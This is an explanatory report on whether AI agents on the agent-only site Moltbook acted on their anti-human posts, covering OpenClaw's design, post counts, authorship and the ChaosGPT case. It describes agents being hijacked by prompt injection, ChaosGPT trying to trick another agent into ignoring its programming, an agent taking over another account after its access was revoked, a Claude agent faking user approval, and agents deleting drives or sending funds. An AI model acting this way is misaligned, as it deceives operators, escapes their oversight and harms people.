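# Whether AI agents have acted on their anti-human posts

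## The agents, their access and their hostile posts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it run commands, browse the web and send messages. The person who sets up and runs an agent is its operator. In late January 2026, thousands of agents began posting on Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit where agents are supposed to write and people only to watch. Some posts were hostile, meaning they expressed contempt for people as a group, or called for or welcomed people's defeat or replacement. Press coverage followed within days, much of it about machines plotting against humanity.

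An agent that controls someone's files, email and accounts could act on a hostile post by sabotaging that person's work, leaking the data, attacking a third party or trying to recruit other agents. Judging whether any agent has done so first requires knowing what these agents can do, how they come to post, and who wrote the posts under their names.

### How an OpenClaw agent works

Many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. The program, previously named Clawdbot and Moltbot, had over 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub two months after its release (Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). OpenClaw runs on the operator's own computer, so it can open and change files there directly (Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit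 for bots, alarms the tech world*, for the Associated Press). It also connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal.

OpenClaw sends text to a separate language model that the operator chooses, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and acts on the model's output. For example, if the operator writes, "Find the March invoice and send it to my accountant," OpenClaw passes this to the model along with a list of available tools. The model returns a request to search a folder, and OpenClaw runs the search and sends back the results. The model then returns a request to email the right file to the accountant, OpenClaw sends the email, and the model outputs a message that the job is done. Operators can add "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with code, for particular tasks.

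The model keeps nothing from one session to the next. The default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* include the line "You wake up fresh each session". The software carries information over in plain text files, which it gives the model at the start of each session. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists them: AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, USER.md describes the operator's preferences, dated logs record what happened each day, and MEMORY.md keeps facts worth keeping for longer. SOUL.md is the persona file, which sets out who the agent is and how it should behave. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's guide to its own agents, describes this as "personality, values, communication style".

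An operator who writes scorn for humans into an agent's persona file, SOUL.md, is likely to get scornful posts. The file is therefore the first thing to examine when an agent turns hostile, as it was with MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked a software maintainer. But the agent can also write to the folder that holds the file, so it may have written some of the lines itself in an earlier session.

An agent can post while its operator sleeps because of the heartbeat, a timer that starts the model without any message from a person. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* as of May 2026, the timer fired every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. Each time, the model received an instruction to read the file HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and send back a fixed acknowledgment if nothing needed attention. If the file did not exist, the run still went ahead and the model decided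 what to do.

Operators saw little of this because, by default, the software did not send heartbeat results to anyone, and the chat history hid both the timed prompts and the bare acknowledgments. Those turns could remain in the transcript, the record of an agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning, but operators had to look for them there. By November 2026 the developers had replaced the heartbeat with an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check". According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, it still runs every 30 minutes by default, and it now reports to the operator by direct message.

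To sign an agent up for Moltbook, the operator sends it Moltbook's skill, as the German broadcaster DW described. The agent registers, receives an API key, which is a password for programs, and gives the operator a link. The operator then posts a tweet to claim the agent. A copy of the skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public directory of skills, also has the agent add an instruction to its heartbeat file to fetch a page from moltbook.com and follow it if at least four hours have passed since the last visit. The agent then reads and posts without further requests, and takes instructions from a web page that its operator does not control.

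### What each kind of access allows

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) noted that OpenClaw gives an agent direct access to the operating system, the command line and the browser, and that some agents on Moltbook control real cryptocurrency wallets. An agent starts in its own folder, but its tools can reach the rest of the computer unless the operator turns on a sandbox, a sealed-off area for running programs. Version 2.0 (August 2026) still left the sandbox off by default. Operators differ in how much they connect, so the table below describes kinds of access rather than a typical agent.

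| Access | What the agent can do with it | What it would still need to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Shell (typed commands on the operator's computer) | Read, change, copy or delete the operator's files; install and run programs | Passwords for other machines, or a security flaw it can exploit |
| Email and messaging | Read private correspondence; send messages and files in the operator's name | A recipient who believes the message and does what it asks |
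| Browser | Read public pages; fill in forms; use any site where the operator is logged in | Logins for other sites; the operator's phone where a site sends a code to it; a payment card |
| Accounts and API keys | Post, comment and publish code under the account's name | Consent from whoever runs a project or site before its code or rules change |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Send the funds it holds, usually with no way to reverse the payment | More money than the balance; a person willing to be paid for work in the physical world |

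An agent needs very little from the right-hand column to harm its operator. With a shell and an inbox, it can already wipe a disk or email private documents to a stranger. Carrying out the larger threats in hostile posts, such as human extinction, would require nearly everything in that column and much more.

An agent can also leak data without being hostile. OpenClaw agents usually have what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a means of sending messages out. Nolan (2026) warned in the *Fortune* article *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that a single malicious prompt could lead an agent to send out private data or empty a wallet without the operator noticing. In this technique, called prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Agents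 on Moltbook read text from strangers all day, and some posts contain commands meant for them.

### What the hostile posts contained, and how many there were

An agent named "evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called for the "total deletion" of human influence and drew 2,966 comments, according to *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026). Other posts talked more of liberation than destruction. In "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", an agent named EnronEnjoyer encouraged other agents to question and break their safety guidelines. Some defiant posts were advertisements. One of the most upvoted posts that Jiang and colleagues collected, "$SHIPYARD - We Did Not Come Here to Obey", advertised a cryptocurrency token.

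High scores on such posts are a poor measure of how many agents supported them. A post titled "NUCLEAR WAR" reached 730,718 points in a dataset where Zhang and colleagues counted 27,269 agents. Another post in the same dataset contained working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once.

The best count of hostile posts also comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched 137,485 posts from Moltbook's first nine days for keywords. They found 646 anti-human posts (0.47%) and 13,644 pro-human ones (9.92%). A keyword search misses contempt expressed in unexpected words, and it picks up jokes. Zhang and colleagues judged the anti-human material "marginal and often satirical".

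A much larger figure comes from the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*. Its researchers had a language model sort 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February into classes, and 29,449 of them, or 12.88%, landed in the class "manipulative". (Zhang and colleagues also report a 12.88%, for posts about consciousness and agency. The match is a coincidence.)

The two figures differ mainly because they count different things. The manipulative class includes anti-human rhetoric, but also love-bombing (winning someone over with a flood of affection), appeals to fear, exclusion of outsiders and demands for obedience. An agent that flatters newcomers to draw them into a mock religion can therefore be classed as manipulative without saying anything against people. When the researchers checked about 400 posts by hand, they disagreed with the model most often over this class, and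 they warn that it may be too broad. The class also misses some hostile posts, because any post that fitted two classes went into the more severe one. A hostile manifesto with a scam attached, for example, counted as "malicious".

Estimates of the share of manipulative posts also vary. Jiang and colleagues used nearly the same definition on 44,376 posts from before 1 February and got 6.71%, about half the other estimate. The gap may be partly a real change over two weeks and partly an effect of the classifier. People also find posts hard to classify. When the team's two human annotators first rated how toxic posts were, their agreement score was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After they rewrote their guidelines, it rose to 0.75.

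If the 0.47% rate that Zhang and colleagues found held across the posts that 10a Labs collected, about 1,075 of those posts would be anti-human, less than 4% of the manipulative class. The true share of anti-human posts is probably somewhat above 0.47%, because keywords miss some of them, but neither dataset supports a figure near 12.88%.

### Who wrote them

A person may have written a post that appears under an agent's name, or chosen its topic. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told Huamani that Moltbook was probably a mixture of text by people, text by AI, and text by AI on topics that people had chosen. Agents can also write in a hostile tone without being told to. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School said in the same article that models have learned from Reddit posts and from science fiction about AI,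 so an agent told to post something will produce what looks like a Reddit comment full of themes from that fiction.

People could also post without using an agent, since anyone holding an agent's API key can do so from an ordinary script. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle meant to admit only AI, but 10a Labs found that a person can solve it by hand or by giving it to a language model.

The worst breach was in the site's own database. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that one key, visible in the website's public code, let anyone read and change almost everything in it, including the keys of about 1.5 million agents, Nolan reported. Gal Nagli of Wiz was able to pose as any agent and edit any existing post. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and restarted on 3 February with every agent's key reset. Outsiders therefore had the means to write or rewrite any post from the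 site's first days, when the most famous hostile posts appeared. It is not known which of those posts, if any, outsiders wrote or changed.

The same database showed that only about 17,000 people were behind the site's headline figure of 1.5 million agents. Nagli told Huamani about having one agent register a million accounts, which would be well over half the total. Some of the most widely shared evidence did not come from the site. The newsletter Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* noted that the screenshots the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy quoted in a much-repeated remark about Moltbook were fake.

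*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how much of the posting was autonomous. It uses the heartbeat as a test. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will make the intervals irregular. For each account with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. Li read scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 7,807 accounts, 26.5% scored below 0.5, 36.8% scored above 1, and 36.7% were in between.

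Li then traced six viral themes, including the anti-human manifestos, back to the accounts that started them. Three of those accounts had irregular posting rhythms, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify. In the abstract, Li calls the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven", but three accounts out of six are too few to support that. Still, none of the six was clearly autonomous, so the best-known posts aren't evidence of what agents write when left alone.

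Li used the restart as a second check. Every operator had to log their agent in again, so agents with attentive operators should have come back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular posting rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall.

Timing is a limited test of human involvement. Li acknowledges that irregular posting can come from unreliable hosting or an odd schedule. A steady rhythm shows only that nobody was prompting the agent post by post. An operator may still have written the hostility into the persona file weeks earlier, and the agent would then post hostile messages every four hours.

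Other evidence supports Li's. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as duplicate text or numbered variants of one name, consistent with a single operator running many accounts. 10a Labs concluded that the agents are not fully autonomous and work more like "directed personas", but that once running, they keep producing and answering posts in ways no single person controls. These studies do not support treating a hostile post as an agent's own view by default. But they also do not justify dismissing every such post as a human prank, since about a quarter of the accounts Li could classify posted on a machine-like schedule.

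### Moltbook since the first weeks

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The price is not public. The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Meta was more interested in Moltbook's registry of agents than in their conversations. In an internal post that the news site The Decoder quoted, Meta executive Vishal Shah praised a system in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Meta promised existing users only temporary access.

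The site has nonetheless stayed up. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents and counted about 207,000 of them as verified by a person. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analyzes over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Also in October, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted to connect billions of its own Muse agents in one network "as quickly as possible" (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, Gizmodo). The three counts of hostile or manipulative posts all stop by 13 February, and the largest covers less than 6% of the posts analyzed in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

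## What would count as acting on a hostile post

Even a complete count of hostile posts would not show what the agents did afterwards. Suppose an agent posts on Monday that people are obsolete, and on Tuesday it deletes its operator's photographs. The agent may have been acting on its post. The operator may also have asked for more disk space and the agent handled the request badly, or a stranger may have hidden the instruction in an email. The order of events isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

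Follow-through is an act by the same agent that matches its hostile post and that the attitude in the post explains. It requires five things:

1. A model wrote the post.
2. The agent that wrote the post also carried out the act.
3. The act had an effect beyond the post itself.
4. The act matches what the post expressed.
5. The attitude in the post explains the act better than an operator's order, injected text or an ordinary task does.

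### How the conditions work

Many Moltbook cases are doubtful on authorship alone, because people could write under agents' names. The authorship condition covers only who wrote the words, so a model that writes a manifesto at an operator's request is still its author. The request matters later, in judging why the agent acted.

A shared account name is poor evidence that the same agent wrote the post and carried out the act. The flaw in Moltbook's database let outsiders pose as any agent, and agents can also switch accounts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects reports of AI misbehavior that users posted on X. In one report, an agent took over another agent's account to keep posting after its operator revoked its access to Discord.

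It is also unclear what makes an agent the same agent over time. Operators can change the model, though the agent's folder of files usually persists. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, from The Shamblog, reported that MJ Rathbun's operator used several models from different companies. Contempt in a post can therefore affect a later act only if something carries it over. The persona file or the memory file might do that, or the agent might reread its own post. The model may also have a trained tendency that produces both the post and the act. An investigator would therefore want the agent's files as they stood between the two events.

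A workable standard for acting on a hostile post is that the act must harm people, or weaken their control over the agent, in a way the post endorsed. Hostile posts tend to be about humanity, but an agent with a shell and an inbox can harm one person or one company, so no agent could meet a standard that required an attack on humanity. Counting any damage to anyone would be too broad, because it would include every software fault. EnronEnjoyer called for agents to break their safety guidelines, so an agent switching off its own restrictions would match that post, but an agent running up a large bill would not.

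The condition about explanation is the hardest to apply, partly because it invites talk of what an agent "wanted". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend), comparing it with old attempts to show that apes could learn language. It asks researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use control conditions and avoid language about mental states that the evidence doesn't support. The five conditions require only that the hostile attitude, wherever it is stored, affected what the agent did, not that the agent felt hatred.

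An operator could in principle test whether the hostile lines led the agent to delete the photographs. The operator would restore the agent's files and give it the same task many times, then repeat the runs with the hostile lines removed. Many runs are needed because a model can respond differently to identical input. If the agent deletes the photographs about as often in both sets, the hostility did not explain the deletion.

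### Acts that fall short

A post that announces harm is only a threat until the agent acts on it. Some posts report the harm as already done. If the agent's statement is the only evidence, the report is a claimed act. The Blaze, a conservative American news site, described a Moltbook post whose author said it had designed a "kill switch" for human brains from a 1983 CIA document about sound. According to the post, 6.7 billion devices were already infected and waiting to play the signal. The CIA document is real, but an infection on that scale would be easy to confirm because it would leave traces on phones all over the world.

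Agents also report things they never did when no hostility is involved. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, the chatbot Grok spent several months telling a user about review queues, ticket numbers and teams of human reviewers that did not exist. In another, an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi failed to start Claude Opus as its operator had asked, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. So an agent's statement that it sabotaged something is weak evidence that it did.

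A directed act is one the operator asked for, either outright or through the goal or persona given to the agent. In these cases, what the agent writes may not show why it acted. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One of them, running on Claude Sonnet 4, noted a safety concern about creating a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition but went ahead because the user had requested it. Another reasoned that a file setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, but applied the insecure one anyway. Since a request can be enough to make an agent act against its own written objection, an agent that posts contempt for people and then harms someone on orders may have done so only because of the orders.

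A hijacked agent acts on somebody else's orders. Li cites a finding by the Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian institute, that 2.6% of Moltbook's content contained prompt injection. Persuasion can work as well as a hidden command. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent that managed a cryptocurrency project's funds. When a stranger asked it for 4 SOL, the Solana network's currency, it sent about $270,000 worth of the project's tokens. If that agent had posted something hostile the day before, the transfer would have looked like an attack on its owners, even though the stranger's message prompted it.

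The remaining case is harm without hostility, where an agent does damage during an ordinary task. Google's Antigravity coding tool, for example, erased a user's entire D: drive after a request to clear a cache. Such accidents are common enough that an accident is the natural first guess even when the agent has also posted something hostile. Shaffer Shane and colleagues likewise told the model that graded their reports to assume a mundane error if in doubt. Under this presumption, however, an agent that disguised sabotage as a mistake would be taken for a careless one.

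### When publishing is the act

The requirement of an effect beyond the post is hard to apply when the harm consists of words. The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in the 1950s that people do things by speaking. For example, someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not just describing one. Austin also distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as threatening, from its effects, such as frightening the listener. A hostile post could be an act in both senses. But if upsetting readers were enough, every hostile post would count as acting on itself, and there would be no separate follow-through to investigate.

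A better rule is that a post counts as an act when it injures an identifiable person or organization in some way beyond expressing contempt. Publishing an operator's passwords or home address meets that rule as soon as a stranger can read them. So does sending someone a threat with a demand, which is blackmail. A false and damaging statement about a named person meets it once other people have read it, which makes MJ Rathbun the hardest case, because its attack on the maintainer was a blog post. Incitement is different because the injury depends on somebody else. A call for other agents to rise up remains a hostile post unless at least one agent or person acts on it.

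In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a chatbot on posts from the forum 4chan and let it post there without telling the forum's users. Kilcher considered it a harmless prank, but Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2022), described it as 30,000 discriminatory comments on a forum with many underage users. The comments themselves were the harm, but they would not count as follow-through under the rule, because Kilcher had set the bot up to post and there was no further act for the comments to explain. The rule therefore leaves out some real harm, and someone studying online abuse would need a different one.

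### What evidence can settle it

The five kinds of evidence below run from weakest to strongest, by how many of the conditions each could settle if it were genuine.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The post alone, or a screenshot of it | That someone produced these words | Who wrote them, whether the site ever carried them, whether anything happened |
| Platform logs | Which account posted, when, and what it later edited | Who controlled the account; what the agent did elsewhere |
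| Traces held by third parties, such as a code host, a mail provider or the victim | That the act took place, when, and with what effect | Why it took place |
| The operator's account | What instructions the agent had and how closely anyone watched it | Whether the operator is telling the truth |
| The full transcript, with the persona and memory files | Every instruction the model received and every action it took | Whether the written reasoning reflects the real cause |

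A third party's records are usually more trustworthy than the operator's word, because an operator has reasons to play down any part in the harm, or to exaggerate the agent's independence if the story is attracting attention. The operator's account still ranks above them because a code host's records cannot show what the operator typed. In the MJ Rathbun case, The Shamblog used GitHub's records to reconstruct when the agent was active, but could not tell from them whether anyone had told it to attack. The best evidence short of a transcript is therefore an operator's account that third-party records support.

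Even a transcript can mislead readers about who ordered an act. In one case in *Scheming in the wild*, a Claude agent generated a message approving the release of a website, released it, and then told the user that the approval had come from them. The message looked like the user's order, and only the software's record of who sent each message could show that it wasn't. The reasoning a model writes before acting may also differ from the process that produced the act, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise more caution with cases that rest mainly on reasoning than with cases that rest on what an agent did.

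Their scale runs from 0 to 9. A bare claim with no transcript, screenshot or link scores 2, and a report needs at least 5 to count as an incident. Of 183,420 posts that passed a first filter, 895 reached that level, describing 698 separate incidents. None scored 9, and only MJ Rathbun's attack scored 8. The scale is useful for weeding out rumors, but it mixes the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the act. A small misdeed can score no higher than 6, even with perfect documentation, and concealment can raise an incident's score. But an agent that acts on its posts may conceal nothing, since it has already announced its intentions. It makes more sense to judge the evidence for an act separately from how bad the act was.

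### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT is the best-known early example of an agent that threatened humanity and then acted on the threat. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer created it by modifying Auto-GPT, a free program that had appeared about a week earlier. Auto-GPT has a language model break a goal into steps, carries out each step with tools, and returns the results to the model so it can choose the next step. The programmer told this version to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. It ran in "continuous mode", so it did not need approval for each step.

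ChaosGPT's programmer supplied its attitude as well as its goals. According to The Decoder, the software's character was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'* shows that the goal of causing chaos came with a note that the AI "finds pleasure in creating chaos and destruction".

A video of about 25 minutes, posted on 5 April, recorded the run. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It then started a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching Google by itself. According to Vice's *Someone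 Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), the total effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. In one, ChaosGPT called humans "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and said it was committed to eliminating them.

A second video followed within a week. The agent's displayed reasoning was that destroying humanity "might require me to gain more power and resources", so manipulating people on Twitter was more achievable. Its attempts were unsubtle, and one tweet read, "The masses are easily swayed." The account had about 2,600 followers when Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* covered this stage, and about 10,000 when Harrison Dupré wrote *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* for the news site Futurism. The figure of 19 was therefore an early count. Harrison Dupré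 judged that most of the followers were onlookers rather than supporters.

ChaosGPT probably wrote its own tweets, since its on-screen plan to call humanity destructive and selfish is close to the tweet that followed. It is less certain that the program sent them itself. Futurism listed its tools as web browsing, reading and writing files, communicating with other GPT agents, and running code. That list doesn't include a direct connection to Twitter, so the programmer may have copied the text across, but that wouldn't change who wrote it. The same run produced the tweets and the searches, and a week later the program was planning replies to comments on its "previous tweets", so it is reasonable to treat it as one agent throughout. Its search for nuclear weapons is also consistent with its tweets about eliminating humans.

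ChaosGPT fails the test of effect. Its Google searches changed nothing outside the computer that ran them, and the one agent it tried to enlist was a copy it had started itself, which refused. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the failure to ChaosGPT's inability to plan over the long term, hack computers, or survive and spread. Failed attempts therefore deserve a separate record, because an agent that tries to do harm and can't is different from one that never tries, and the difference matters more as agents become more capable.

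The tweets also do not explain ChaosGPT's search for weapons. According to Vice, the search came before the tweets, so they cannot have caused it. The goals and character that the programmer typed in explain both equally well. All of this rests on videos that the programmer chose to make and publish, and the many news stories about ChaosGPT add little independent evidence because they describe the same footage.

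### Whether an assigned goal rules out follow-through

One objection to the verdict that ChaosGPT performed a directed act is that every agent gets its goals from somewhere, whether from the company that trained the model, from the operator, or from text it has read. If receiving a goal from a person disqualifies an act, no act by an agent could qualify. An arsonist who threatens to burn down a house, and then does, has carried out the threat even if somebody else paid for the fire. ChaosGPT's programmer also chose only its goals. Nobody told the program to look for a nuclear bomb, to use Twitter, or to deceive the agent it had started.

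On this view, the assigned goal changes only who is responsible, since the victims are harmed just as much when the agent is obeying. Such cases matter in practice because, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* points out, once someone builds an AI that can do severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for it.

The objection is right about harm and responsibility, but it doesn't show that the post explained the act. The arsonist's threat is informative because the arsonist could have turned the job down. ChaosGPT's tweets revealed nothing that its list of goals had not already made plain. The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5. If so, the same model searched for weapons under ChaosGPT's instructions and refused to help under the second agent's. In that case, the difference came from the instructions and not from a general attitude toward people in the model.

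An act therefore doesn't count as follow-through if the operator asked for it, or asked for something that a reader of the instructions would expect it to be a step toward. For example, an agent told to destroy humanity could be expected to search for weapons. But if an operator sets an agent to fix software bugs, and it begins posting contempt for human programmers and then corrupts a project's files, the corruption could still be follow-through, because a reader of the instructions would not expect it. The operator might still be responsible for the damage because they left the agent unwatched.

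Some persona files fall between these cases because they encourage an agent to be combative but don't ask it to harm anyone. Here the answer depends on how far the agent's act went beyond the file's wording and on whether the operator or the agent wrote the relevant lines.

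## Reported sabotage, leaks and lawsuits against operators

An agent can harm its operator more easily than it can harm other people, because it already has the operator's files, inbox and logins. Early in 2026, people widely shared several Moltbook posts in which agents appeared to do this. One agent said it was publishing its operator's identity, another said it was suing its operator, and a third said it had locked its operator out of their accounts.

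A grudge against one operator isn't strictly a hostile post, because it expresses no contempt for people in general. It would still be alarming if an agent acted on such a grudge, and the five conditions can test whether any agent did.

### The identity-release post

In the most alarming of these posts, an agent complained that its operator had belittled it and said it was publishing the operator's identity in return. If the details belonged to a real person, publishing them was itself the harmful act. The agent also gave its motive in the post, so an investigator would not need to look for a later act or work out its cause.

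It is not publicly known whether the post's details were real. No operator appears to have come forward as the victim, and nobody appears to have published a check of them or traced the post to its first appearance. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?*, an article from the cryptocurrency news site Yellow, mentioned reports of agents "doxxing" users (publishing their private information) but gave no details of any case.

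It should have been fairly easy to check whether the person named in the post was the agent's operator. Operators claim their agents by tweeting from their own accounts, so an investigator could have compared the name with the owner of the account that claimed the agent. If nobody had claimed it, there would be no particular reason to think it had an operator by that name.

According to The Hans India's *Moltbook’s ‘AI Uprising’ Buzz Debunked*, an agent made a similar claim, that it had taken over a credit card, and users noticed that the card number was invalid. It is unclear whether this was the same post. Anyone can run a basic test on a card number without contacting a bank, because issuers calculate the last digit from the others. A random number fails this test nine times in ten. Language models also invent convincing specifics without malice, as Grok did with its ticket numbers and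 review queues.

Even if the details were real, they would not prove that the agent leaked them. Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to tell whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). A person with a grudge could have exposed an enemy through an agent's account and used the agent's supposed motive to avoid suspicion. Without a real victim or a transcript, the post is only a claim that the agent leaked the details.

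### The lawsuit and the bet on it

Another agent accused its operator of unpaid overtime and emotional distress, according to *Moltbook Mirror*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune. The agent complained that it had to debug code around the clock and that the operator had called its code "verbose", and it claimed to have hired an AI lawyer. The article describes this as a lawsuit the agent had "filed", but its screenshot caption calls it a legal threat. The post may well have been a joke. In the same article, another agent offers its operator for sale, listing him as "used" and an "expert at scrolling Twitter".

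Soon afterward, people circulated what looked like a real small-claims suit with an agent as the plaintiff. In *Moltbook*, the legal technology site Artificial Lawyer called it a stunt, because an agent by itself is neither a legal person nor a corporate entity. That is a good reason to expect the suit to fail, but it doesn't show who filed it, since people often file hopeless claims.

A better reason for doubt is that a court claim normally needs a signature and a fee, which a person usually supplies. An agent with a browser and a payment card might be able to complete an online form by itself. A transcript of it doing so during a job unrelated to lawsuits would be strong evidence that it acted on its own, but nobody appears to have published one.

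People also had a financial reason to file. On the betting site Polymarket, they could buy shares in the prediction that a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February 2026. A winning share pays one dollar, so a price of 19 cents implies a chance of about 19%. Struct, a site that displays trading records, also shows the contract's terms:

- The suit had to be in a US court, with an AI agent associated with Moltbook as the plaintiff and a human individual as the defendant.
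- The court did not have to recognize the agent as a person, and the suit counted even if the court later dismissed it.
- A person could file on the agent's behalf, as long as the filing clearly named or described the agent as the plaintiff or the party with the real interest.
- A person merely posing as an agent did not count, unless court records or a consensus of credible reports confirmed that the plaintiff was an AI system.

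Under these terms, a bettor could buy shares and then help bring about the event. At 19 cents, a thousand shares cost $190 and would return $1,000, which would more than cover the fee for a small claim in most courts. There is no evidence that whoever filed the suit had placed a bet. Yellow reported that some traders warned that any filing, whatever its merit, could trigger a "Yes". The price rose from 19 to 45 cents in a single day.

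By 1 February the implied probability had briefly reached 100%, according to Wallstreetcn's *How far is it from AI agents suing humans?* (2026). The last trades that Struct lists priced "Yes" at 99.9 cents, so traders were almost certain that the contract would pay out. In total, 1,372 traders had traded about $663,000 in the market.

The bet depended only on whether a suitable filing existed, so it could pay out without any agent having decided to sue, and the defendant didn't have to be the agent's operator. Some readers still took the rising price as a sign that agents were about to turn on people. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, asked whether agents had opened Pandora's box.

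The suit therefore does not meet the condition that the agent itself carried out the act. A court record would be good evidence that someone filed the suit, because the court has no stake in the story, but it could not show whose idea the suit was. Most likely, a person staged it for attention or money. Artificial Lawyer noted that some operators had designed their agents to shock so that people would share the screenshots, and cited the Polymarket bet as an example of the interest this attracted.

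### Lock-outs, slow work and spoiled tasks

The evidence for the claim that an agent locked its operator out of their accounts turned out to be false. The Hans India reported that the supposed proof was a Yahoo screenshot that had circulated online for years. Buziness Bytes' *Are AI Agents Becoming Self-Aware?* credits social media users with this discovery, but its account follows the Hans India article so closely that it adds little independent support. Such a lockout is still plausible, because many sites let anyone with access to a person's inbox reset their password, so an agent that controls its operator's email could do the same.

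A false screenshot doesn't prove that no lock-out took place, but a real lock-out would leave better evidence. The email provider would have a record of the password change, and the operator would have good reason to complain. The operator would also still have the computer that runs the agent and could turn it off.

Other viral evidence from the site was no better. According to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, linked two of three widely shared screenshots to people who were marketing apps, and the post in the third did not exist. The sample was small and Stewart did not pick it at random, but the screenshots were among the posts that had alarmed people most.

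Some of the debunking went too far. The Hans India quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who said, "The AI does only what you tell it to do," but agents sometimes do more than they are told. Sharma's (2026) *AI agent hacks gym booking system* reports that when an Australian operator asked an OpenClaw agent for a place in a gym class, the agent also removed a stranger from a waiting list without being asked. The lock-out story fails because its evidence was false, not because agents can't do things their operators don't want.

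Claims that an agent deliberately worked slowly or spoiled a task are harder to check, because models often take longer than expected or make mistakes anyway. An agent's own account of its work is also unreliable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an agent that said it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs. He points out that no AI could think about such a problem for weeks, and that Moltbook's agents had existed for only a few weeks. The agent had made up this work history, and a post about spoiling a task could also be made up.

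Alexander suggests asking whether a post has real causes and real effects. Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site, and its operator later tells it to make money by building either another crypto site or an online shop. If the complaint makes the agent more likely to choose the shop, it reflects something true about how the agent behaves, whatever the agent does or doesn't feel. Alexander also imagines an agent religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath. The test is whether operators find their projects delayed one day a week.

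An operator could test a sabotage post in the same way, by comparing how long similar jobs took and how often they failed before and after it. The operator could also look for the grudge in the agent's dated logs and MEMORY.md. If the files contain no trace of it, and the agent did not reread its post, a slow job probably has another cause. No operator appears to have published such a comparison for an agent that claimed to be working slowly on purpose. Platformer wrote that some of the real-world acts agents described on Moltbook could not be independently verified.

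Even if the agents are only playing a part, their acts can do harm, so it is still necessary to check what they have done. The Express Tribune called the view that they are playing a part the "Roleplay Theory", and Mollick's remark about science fiction supports it. Role-play may well explain the posts, but if an agent playing a resentful worker deletes a project, the operator has still lost the project. Alexander makes a similar point by comparing such an agent to a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he raises a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor.

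### Confirmed leaks and the search for sabotage

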